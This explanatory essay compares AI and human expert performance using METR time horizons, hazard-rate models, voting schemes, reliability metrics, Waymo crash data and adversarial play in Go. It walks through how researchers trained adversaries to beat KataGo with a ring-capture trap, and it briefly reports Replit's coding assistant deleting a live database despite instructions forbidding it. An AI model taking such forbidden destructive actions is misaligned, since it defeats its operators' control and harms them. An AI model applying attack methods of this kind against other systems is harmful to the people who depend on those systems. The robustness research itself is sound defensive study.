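Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5 fitted this pattern. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR measured its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 5.5.

The ratio then appeared to grow. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of almost 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, a ratio of about ten. On these figures, a customer who wanted the model to succeed four times in five could give it tasks only about a tenth as long as a customer who would accept success half the time.

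Part of that gap comes from the choice of curve, as METR (2026) showed in a review of its own method. The fitted curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even those. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better record. The ratio between the two horizons dropped to about four. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The figures for Opus 4.6 are therefore compatible with a ratio from about four to ten.

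METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on a few faulty tasks. If scoring is broken on one task in a hundred, even a perfect system gets only 99%.

### METR's update of November 2026

By May 2026, METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks, none of which was longer than 30 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reach a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as the long-run trend Kwa and colleagues reported. At that pace, the horizon would pass a working month of 167 hours in the second half of 2027. Kwa and colleagues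 had projected that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. They are weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

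Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

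Results on real work are also weaker than a 27-hour horizon suggests. OpenAI reported in the same week that when employees gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

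*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the difference between METR-style horizons and the companies' internal figures at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, at an 80% success rate. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general index of capability, so the ratios mix errors in that conversion with real differences between the tasks. The direction of the difference is still what compounding errors would predict, because METR's main tasks are self-contained and give clear feedback, while everyday research often doesn't show the agent that it has gone wrong.

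### Constant and falling hazard rates

A time-horizon curve describes how success falls with length but doesn't explain why. One explanation borrows the hazard rate from the statistics of survival. For an AI agent, this is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given none so far. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), calls a constant hazard rate the simplest model. He had proposed it in 2025 as a starting assumption. It is the continuous version of the 99%-per-step example, and it gives an agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

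S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t and h is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would have a 25% chance at a 54-hour task. Solving for t gives an 80% horizon of 0.32h and a 99% horizon of 0.0145h. For a horizon of 27 hours, these are 8.7 hours and 23 minutes.

Ord changed his mind after Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard to change as a task goes on. The formula becomes

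S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant if the shape k equals 1. It falls with time if k is below 1, as it does for a new machine once its early faults have shown up, and rises if k is above 1, as with ageing. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model. Ord describes the values for AI agents as clustered around 0.6 and gives about 0.37 for people.

The table applies three shapes to the same 50% horizon of 27 hours. Its last column shows the chance of completing a task four times as long.

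| Shape k | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 108-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 6% |
| 0.7 | 5.3 hours | 4 minutes | 16% |
| 0.37 (the estimate for people) | 1.3 hours | 1 second | 31% |

A lower shape parameter means worse results on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and better results on longer ones. By Hamilton's estimates, an agent with the same 50% horizon as a person would do better than the person on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

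The one-second figure is not reliable as a literal estimate, because it comes from extending a curve far beyond the data used to fit it. Ord makes the same point about AI agents. METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the results about equally well, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull on general grounds, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work needs that level of reliability.

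The shape would also matter to anyone supervising an agent. Suppose an agent with a 27-hour horizon is halfway through a 27-hour task and has made no fatal error. With a constant hazard, it has a 71% chance of finishing. With a shape of 0.7, it has a 77% chance, because it has already passed the part of the task where fatal errors are most likely. The 77% figure holds only if the hazard falls within each task, and the curves cannot show whether it does.

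### Falling hazard or different tasks

Success rates on tasks of different lengths can make an agent's hourly risk of a fatal error seem to fall during a task, even when it is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks of each length are hard, with a 50% risk every hour, and half are easy, with a 1% risk. The agent completes 74.5% of one-hour tasks, 45.3% of ten-hour tasks and 40.9% of twenty-hour tasks. Read as the progress of a typical run, these figures imply that the hourly risk starts at 25.5% and falls to about 1% after ten hours. The risk appears to fall because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so the long tasks it completes are nearly all easy.

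Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the problem is general. If METR's slope β is 1 or less, differences between tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve. The right mixture of tasks can even hide a rising hazard. β is 1 or less whenever a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both meet that condition on METR's published figures, so their curves are compatible with falling, constant or rising hazards, and more data of the same kind would not show which is correct.

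The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose at all between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

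### What a 50% success rate means

METR runs each agent several times on each task. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found 83% of these sets of runs were unanimous, meaning the agent passed every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, with chances of success set only by the fitted model, about 60% would still have been unanimous, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent. The 23-point difference shows that tasks of the same length vary a great deal in how hard they are for an AI.

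A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours may thus succeed consistently on some 27-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. For example, METR reports how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, only 3% of sets of six runs would have been all successes or all failures.

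Someone with a single task of unknown difficulty still has about a 50% chance of success. But because the system succeeds mostly on certain tasks, retrying helps less than that figure suggests, and a regular user gains more by learning which tasks the system can handle.

Repeated runs can also help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind, since either way the agent must work for two hours without a fatal error. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time (the 50% point of pass^4) would then be a quarter of the single-run horizon. If the hazard rises during a task, one long run is riskier than several short runs of the same total length, so the four-run horizon would be more than a quarter of the single-run horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's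 data by Merlet Echavarría in which the single-run horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times the four-run horizon. Taken at face value, this suggests that hazards rise as tasks go on.

Zhao's reanalysis found no evidence of falling hazards in any of its main tests on two releases of METR's data. In the newer release, the basic version of the test pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. When Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed completing, the test pointed to a rising hazard for none of the ten. The repeated runs therefore don't support Ord's revised view, but the opposite view, that hazards rise, isn't secure either.

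### The same steps in a longer task

All these readings depend on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't test this because each task has only one length, so Zhao built a task in two lengths. The model starts from a digit and, at each step, multiplies by one listed number and adds another, always arriving at a value from 0 to 9. The short version has 24 steps, and the long version has the same 24 followed by 24 more.

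In the pilot experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and in 573 of 800 runs of the long one, a drop from 87% to 72% on the same steps. The model did worse in the long version on 65 problems, better on 17 and equally well on 18.

Three more experiments on new problems gave the same result. With the settings its developers recommend, Qwen got steps 19 to 24 wrong 1.8% of the time when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

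For Qwen3-8B, most of the loss in accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in the request, even though they added only 144 tokens. When the model received the long lists but had to work out only the first 24 values, its accuracy on those values fell almost as much. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists caused about half of the loss, and some of the rest may come from runs that gave no usable answer.

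Errors were also more frequent in the second half of the long version. If the error rate were steady, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the chance of getting all 48 right was about 50 percentage points lower than that square. This comparison uses only runs of one length, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption.

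The experiments used two fairly small models and an artificial task, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a large agent repairing software. But they show that the simple calculation can be too optimistic. Someone who measured Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 24-step problems and squared it would predict 76% success on 48 steps, but fewer than 76% of the long runs got even halfway without an error.

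### Errors that cause more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found a different way for accuracy to fall during a task. To separate carrying out a plan from making one, they gave each model everything it needed, including a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received new words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

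Small models were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. A single-turn benchmark would have shown almost no difference between them. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on for all the models that answered without first reasoning at length.

Long inputs explained only part of the decline. The more wrong totals Sinha and colleagues planted in the record of earlier turns, the more new mistakes the models made. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A language model continues the text it is given, so a record full of mistakes makes another more likely. Larger models were no less prone to it. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

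Self-conditioning means that errors are not independent. It also makes early detection more valuable, because an unnoticed mistake can corrupt later results and makes further mistakes more likely. Removing the record of earlier work may help, and Zhao's experiments are consistent with this. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new problem with the correct starting value, its error rate returned to the level of the short version, but someone had to supply that value.

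### Containing errors by checking and voting

Checks between the parts of a task can stop one error from ruining the whole task. Suppose an agent with a constant hazard succeeds half the time on a 27-hour task. If failures can't be detected until the end, success takes two full attempts on average, or 54 hours' worth of work. If the task is instead split into three nine-hour parts, each with a 79% chance of success, and any part that fails its check is repeated, the expected work falls to 34 hours' worth and the task always gets done eventually. With one-hour parts, it falls below 28. This calculation assumes that the checks are perfect and that the parts are no harder to do separately.

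Voting can sometimes substitute for a checker when none exists. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

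MAKER used fresh calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call included the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history. MAKER repeated the calls until one answer led every other by three votes, and it discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format because those tended to come from confused reasoning. The system completed all the moves without an error.

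If a single answer is right with probability q and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, a vote that requires a lead of k picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k).

At 99% accuracy per answer and without voting, the chance of completing the puzzle would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes raises the chance to 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. This takes only about four answers per move, since most votes are nearly unanimous. The required lead grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting can remain practical for very long tasks.

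As with a simple majority vote, a common mistake can beat the right answer. Suppose that on one step of the puzzle the model answered correctly 40% of the time and otherwise always made the same mistake. Voting until one answer led by four votes would then choose correctly only 16% of the time on that step, so the whole run would succeed at most 16% of the time. The outcome of a million-step run may therefore depend on the few steps that the model consistently gets wrong.

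The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, each move depends only on the current position, and correct answers are always identical. An agent investigating a fault in a large program has to choose each step itself and may need to remember what it has already tried. METR would not count a job that divides into separate pieces as a long task, because it treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. MAKER therefore shows that compounding errors need not limit work that people know how to divide and check. It gives much less reason for confidence about the debugging and research that METR's long tasks are meant to represent.

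### What compounding does to a verdict of superiority

A claim that an AI system exceeds human experts should include the task length as well as the success rate. If one side completes 99.9% of steps correctly, the other completes 99%, and neither repairs its errors, they will succeed on 99% and 90% of ten-step tasks, but on 90% and 37% of 100-step tasks. A modest lead on short tasks can therefore become large on long ones, though it can also disappear if the side that is ahead on single steps is worse at noticing its mistakes or loses accuracy as its record of earlier work grows.

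The required success rate also affects when AI systems reach a given time horizon. Suppose 50% horizons continue to double every 3.6 months and the curves keep their shape. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would reach 27 hours about 6 months after the 50% horizon did, and the 99% horizon about 22 months after. With a shape parameter of 0.7, the delays would be about 8 and 31 months. At the tenfold gap METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would lag by a year. People who disagree about whether AI has overtaken experts at week-long tasks may therefore agree on the measurements and differ only in the success rate they require.

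Checking and voting are part of the procedure being compared, and people rely on similar methods too. Engineers test parts before assembling them, and colleagues review one another's work. If only the expert or only the AI system can check the work partway through, the comparison mainly measures the value of checking.

The evidence that AI exceeds human experts is strongest on tasks where the work can be checked. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents performed worst without clear feedback, and they found lower success rates on messier tasks of the same length, although performance on those tasks was improving at a similar pace. The 27-hour horizon comes from tasks with checkable answers, where an agent can often test its work and correct it. On a research project of the same length, a poor decision on the first day may produce no error message, and the work built on it can look sound until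 the end.

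## Consistency and worst-case failure

A company that lets an AI system issue refunds needs to know how often the system succeeds. It also needs to know whether the same request will get the same answer tomorrow, how the system handles oddly worded requests, whether a fraudster could trick it, and how much a mistake could cost. These last four all concern worst-case performance, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

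### Three kinds of worst case

The mildest test of worst-case performance takes the worst result from repeated runs on the same task, as pass^k does. Even rare failures of this kind add up under heavy use. A system that fails once in 10,000 requests will fail about 100 times in a million.

Repeating a test with the same input doesn't reveal faults that depend on the input. For example, a system may always understand "cancel my subscription" but never "end my plan". To find such a fault, an evaluator has to vary the wording, the data and the working conditions, and will still miss faults that appear only under variations nobody thought of.

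The hardest test is an opponent who looks for weaknesses. If a system fails on one input in 100,000, it is 99.999% reliable for ordinary users, who come across that input only by chance, but an opponent who knows the input can make the system fail every time. Consistency can even help the opponent, because a trick that worked once will work again.

The harm done by each failure also matters. Suppose one agent makes a $10 mistake once in ten tasks, and another makes a $100,000 mistake once in 10,000. The second succeeds 99.99% of the time, but its mistakes cost an average of $10 a task, compared with $1 for the first. A small firm might survive many $10 mistakes but not one $100,000 mistake. Over 10,000 tasks, the second agent has a 63% chance of making at least one.

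### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to AI agents. It divides reliability into four dimensions and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same? | Five runs of each task |
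| Robustness | Does the agent still succeed when conditions change? | Five rewordings of each task, deliberate tool faults and altered data formats |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence match its results? | The agent rates its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how serious are the violations? | A language model reviews the record of each run |

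The main measure of consistency depends on p, the share of runs of a task that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)².

A task with p = 0.9 scores 0.8², or 0.64, and a task with p = 0.5 scores 0, the lowest possible. A task with p = 0.1 also scores 0.64, because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent too. The formula equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so the score falls linearly as the run-to-run variance described in the first section rises. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one that solves each task 60% of the time scores 0.04.

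With only five runs per task, the formula makes inconsistent agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a true success rate of 50% can't succeed exactly two and a half times in five, so its average score is 0.2 instead of 0. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version had the opposite fault. It gave a score of 0 to every task whose runs didn't all have the same result, until several readers pointed out the error.

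Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The second was the airline part of τ-bench. They kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents became better at judging how likely they were to be right, and the newest ones broke fewer rules. Consistency barely improved, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents handled faulty tools well, but some did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning.

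The apparent size of the reliability gains depends partly on the scale. The agents on the tracker range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and every agent scored at least 0.84 on it, which left little room to improve. The least accurate agent had an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of an agent that was right four times as often, because it failed consistently. The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

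The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can't show whether the pattern still holds for the leading models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on the 50 computer-use tasks in the first section are some evidence of improvement. They give an outcome consistency of 0.97, although most of those tasks were easy for the model.

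The study covers two benchmarks, with a single agent program for each, and relies on a language model to judge safety. It is too small to catch rare disasters reliably. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs, so a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs has only a 12% chance of appearing. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks by an opponent.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

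Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability needs no separate measurement because a capable enough model will also be reliable. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy is perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that developers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until accuracy is perfect, an average score doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time, which users can learn to avoid.

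For consistency, the objection is stronger than this reply suggests. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency must be at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, but 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. A company that needs an agent only for refunds can stop worrying about consistency once the agent handles 99% of them correctly, however it performs on harder benchmarks.

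High accuracy does not guarantee good performance on the other dimensions. An agent that is right 99% of the time may fail on every request in an unusual format, or do enough damage in the remaining 1% to outweigh its correct work. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Consistency is not always desirable. People who use an agent to brainstorm want different answers each time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore let users leave out any dimension that conflicts with their purpose.

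### Adversarial play in Go

The board game Go is a clear test of whether great skill protects a system from a determined opponent. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Later programs became far stronger than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but had no access to the numbers inside the network. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo instead of copying it.

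Their first adversary beat KataGo by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. The researchers added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new adversary against the protected version, and this one found a much more serious weakness.

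The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. Looking further ahead helped KataGo but did not solve the problem.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
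| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary is a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats the amateurs, so no single ranking by strength can describe all three. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

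KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested an explanation in a reply to the 2023 post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A group of stones survives only while it has empty points next to it. Wu thinks KataGo's network counts these points by passing totals from stone to stone, which works along a chain but can count the same points repeatedly around a closed ring. He estimates that large, vulnerable rings arise in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, so KataGo's training, which was mostly games against itself, did little to correct the error. But KataGo lost 97% of its games against an opponent that built such rings on purpose.

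### Attempts to repair the flaw

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to add positions from known attacks to its training. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to resist an adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The third was a new program trained with a vision transformer, a type of network that does not rely on passing information between neighbouring points.

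All three defended programs lost to newly trained adversaries. The results at 512 and 65,536 steps sometimes come from different adversaries.

| Defended program | Adversary's wins at 512 search steps | Adversary's wins at 65,536 search steps |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 91% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | – | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 81% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

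The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary of the work. KataGo needs about 64 steps to play at a superhuman level, while the vision transformer needs about 32,768 to match the top human players.

The vision transformer's defeat suggests that Wu's explanation is incomplete, because the transformer has a different architecture but the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent that shares its weaknesses.

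The defences did help. Each defended version rarely or never lost to the attack it had trained against, and some new attacks worked only when the defender did little searching. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won 4% at 4,096. But attacking still took less computing power than defending. Training that adversary used less than 5% of what had gone into the program it beat. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold against later versions of KataGo.

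### Were the Go programs superhuman?

People who know the programs well have narrowed the claim. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, a co-author of both Go papers, said his team now calls the programs "typically superhuman". Wu called them "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes further, arguing that the best programs are probably not superhuman because a strong human player can beat them. Critics in the comments reply that a computer found the winning strategy by studying KataGo in a way nobody could study a human champion. The post's author answers that chess players often prepare with computers and still get credit when they win.

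The critics are right that no champion has had to play someone who had practised on an exact copy of their brain, so the contest was unfair to KataGo as a comparison of skill at Go. But an AI system sold to the public does face opponents who can study it at leisure, and once the trick was known, Pelrine needed no special access to use it. KataGo also couldn't learn from its defeats during a match, whereas Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach novices to defend against the attack.

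KataGo therefore far exceeded human experts in typical performance but was worse than amateurs at resisting one kind of attack. Both results came from the same program with the same settings, so a claim that KataGo was or wasn't superhuman is incomplete unless it specifies the opponent.

### Waymo's average and its freeway ban

Driverless cars raise the same problem with more at stake. In September 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo reported that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The analysis covered 271 million miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers, or 0.7 per million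 miles instead of 3.8.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the difference varied by city, with Waymo's rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

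Two months after Waymo's announcement, California barred its cars from freeways. The Associated Press reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that three of them had "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101 on November 5. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collision. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company then paused freeway rides in all its markets, and that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped its freeway service in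 California.

The ban is compatible with the 82% figure because Waymo was counting injuries that had happened, while the department was acting on a repeated fault that might kill a road worker. Three cars made the same mistake because they share software. If one human driver misreads a closure, other drivers may still read it correctly, but a fault in Waymo's software affects every car that meets the same conditions. An update can also correct the whole fleet at once, which is impossible with human drivers.

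If Waymo's cars are also much safer than people on freeways, the ban could cause more injuries than the fault would have, by sending passengers back to human drivers. The 82% average doesn't show whether they are, because the risk may vary between types of road as much as it does between cities. It also doesn't show whether the cars prevent deaths at the same rate as injuries. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over the distance in Waymo's analysis, too few for a reliable comparison.

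### Aviation targets and human error

Aviation regulators set stricter limits on failures that would do more harm. Rabanser and colleagues describe a scale that runs from minor to catastrophic. The target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours.

Manufacturers cannot show through test flights alone that an aircraft meets such a target. To be 95% confident, testers would need about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers therefore also analyse the design and install backups. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours.

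This method is hard to apply to AI agents. Two copies of one model have the same blind spots, so one is a poor backup for the other. For example, the anti-ring training that failed in KataGo would have failed in every copy. Rabanser and colleagues add that engineers normally define reliability for a known set of demands and operating conditions, while an agent may encounter any website, tool or instruction. They present their metrics as a first step, not a substitute for the formal guarantees other industries require.

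Human experts would also miss the aviation target. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, so one catastrophic error per billion hours would mean one in every 12,500 careers. Surgeons and pilots make fatal mistakes much more often than that. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, the American road death rate is about one death every three million hours of driving, over 300 times the aviation target. That target applies to aircraft equipment, not to the crew.

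Every expert and every AI system would fail a strict worst-case test, which allows no failure on any input or against any opponent, so failing it is no evidence that a system is below human level. Tseng and colleagues use a more workable standard. They call a Go program "human robust" if no opponent can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. KataGo does not meet this standard because it falls into the ring trap, which amateurs can easily avoid. To apply the standard to Waymo's cars, a regulator would need to know how often human drivers enter the same freeway closures.

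## Which human performance to compare with

Results vary between experts and between one expert's attempts, so a comparison needs to specify a standard for the humans as well as for the AI. "Better than a human expert" can mean better than the average expert, the best expert, one expert's best of several tries, or a team. A system may beat some of these and lose to others on the same task.

### Average experts, top experts and teams

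In an earlier example, experts' attempts at a task averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and an AI system's attempts averaged 80 with a standard deviation of 15. Suppose the experts' spread arises because experts differ in skill, with a standard deviation of 4, and each expert's own attempts vary, with a standard deviation of 3. (Independent spreads combine by their squares, and 4² + 3² = 5².) The formula for the expected best of several attempts then gives a different score for each human comparator.

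| Human comparator | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average expert, one attempt | 100 |
| Average expert, best of ten attempts | 105 |
| Ten experts, best of one attempt each | 108 |
| Most skilled of 100 experts, one attempt | 110 |
| Most skilled of 100 experts, best of ten attempts | 115 |

The system's expected best score in ten attempts is 103, which beats the average expert's single attempt but no other score in the table. A developer could use these data to report that the system won by 3 points, while a critic could use them to report that it lost by 12.

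In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to define expert level by percentiles of people, with a scale called "Levels of AGI". As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, a "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists the same percentiles but calls the 99th "exceptional". In the example, an expert at the 90th percentile of skill averages 105 and one at the 99th averages 109. A percentile identifies which person to compare with, but not which of that person's results to use, and it leaves out teams.

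Aguirre also changes the human standard from tier to tier. His "human-competitive" AI, which ranks below "expert-competitive" AI and full AGI, only has to match an average human.

Teams are usually harder to beat than their members. *TasteBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict which foods a panel of consumers will rate higher. The best model agreed with the panel's average ranking on 66.1% of pairs, slightly more than the median panelist's 65.0%. On a wider set of pairs, the model did about as well as a panel of two. The panelists were untrained consumers, not experts, but the result shows that a model that beats the typical individual may still do worse than a group.

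A whole research field is an even harder standard to meet. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents a research area's literature up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with the papers that the area's researchers published in 2026. The agents fell well short, mainly because they were poor at turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. A single researcher might fall short too, since being an expert doesn't require matching the combined judgment of a field.

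Some older benchmarks mixed human scores from individuals and groups on one leaderboard. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten tests of language understanding. The human score on one test, 80.0%, was an average over individuals, while the 93.6% on another came from majority votes among five people. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently, their majority is right 94% of the time, so equally accurate people could have produced both scores.

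### Equal attempts, equal time and equal cost

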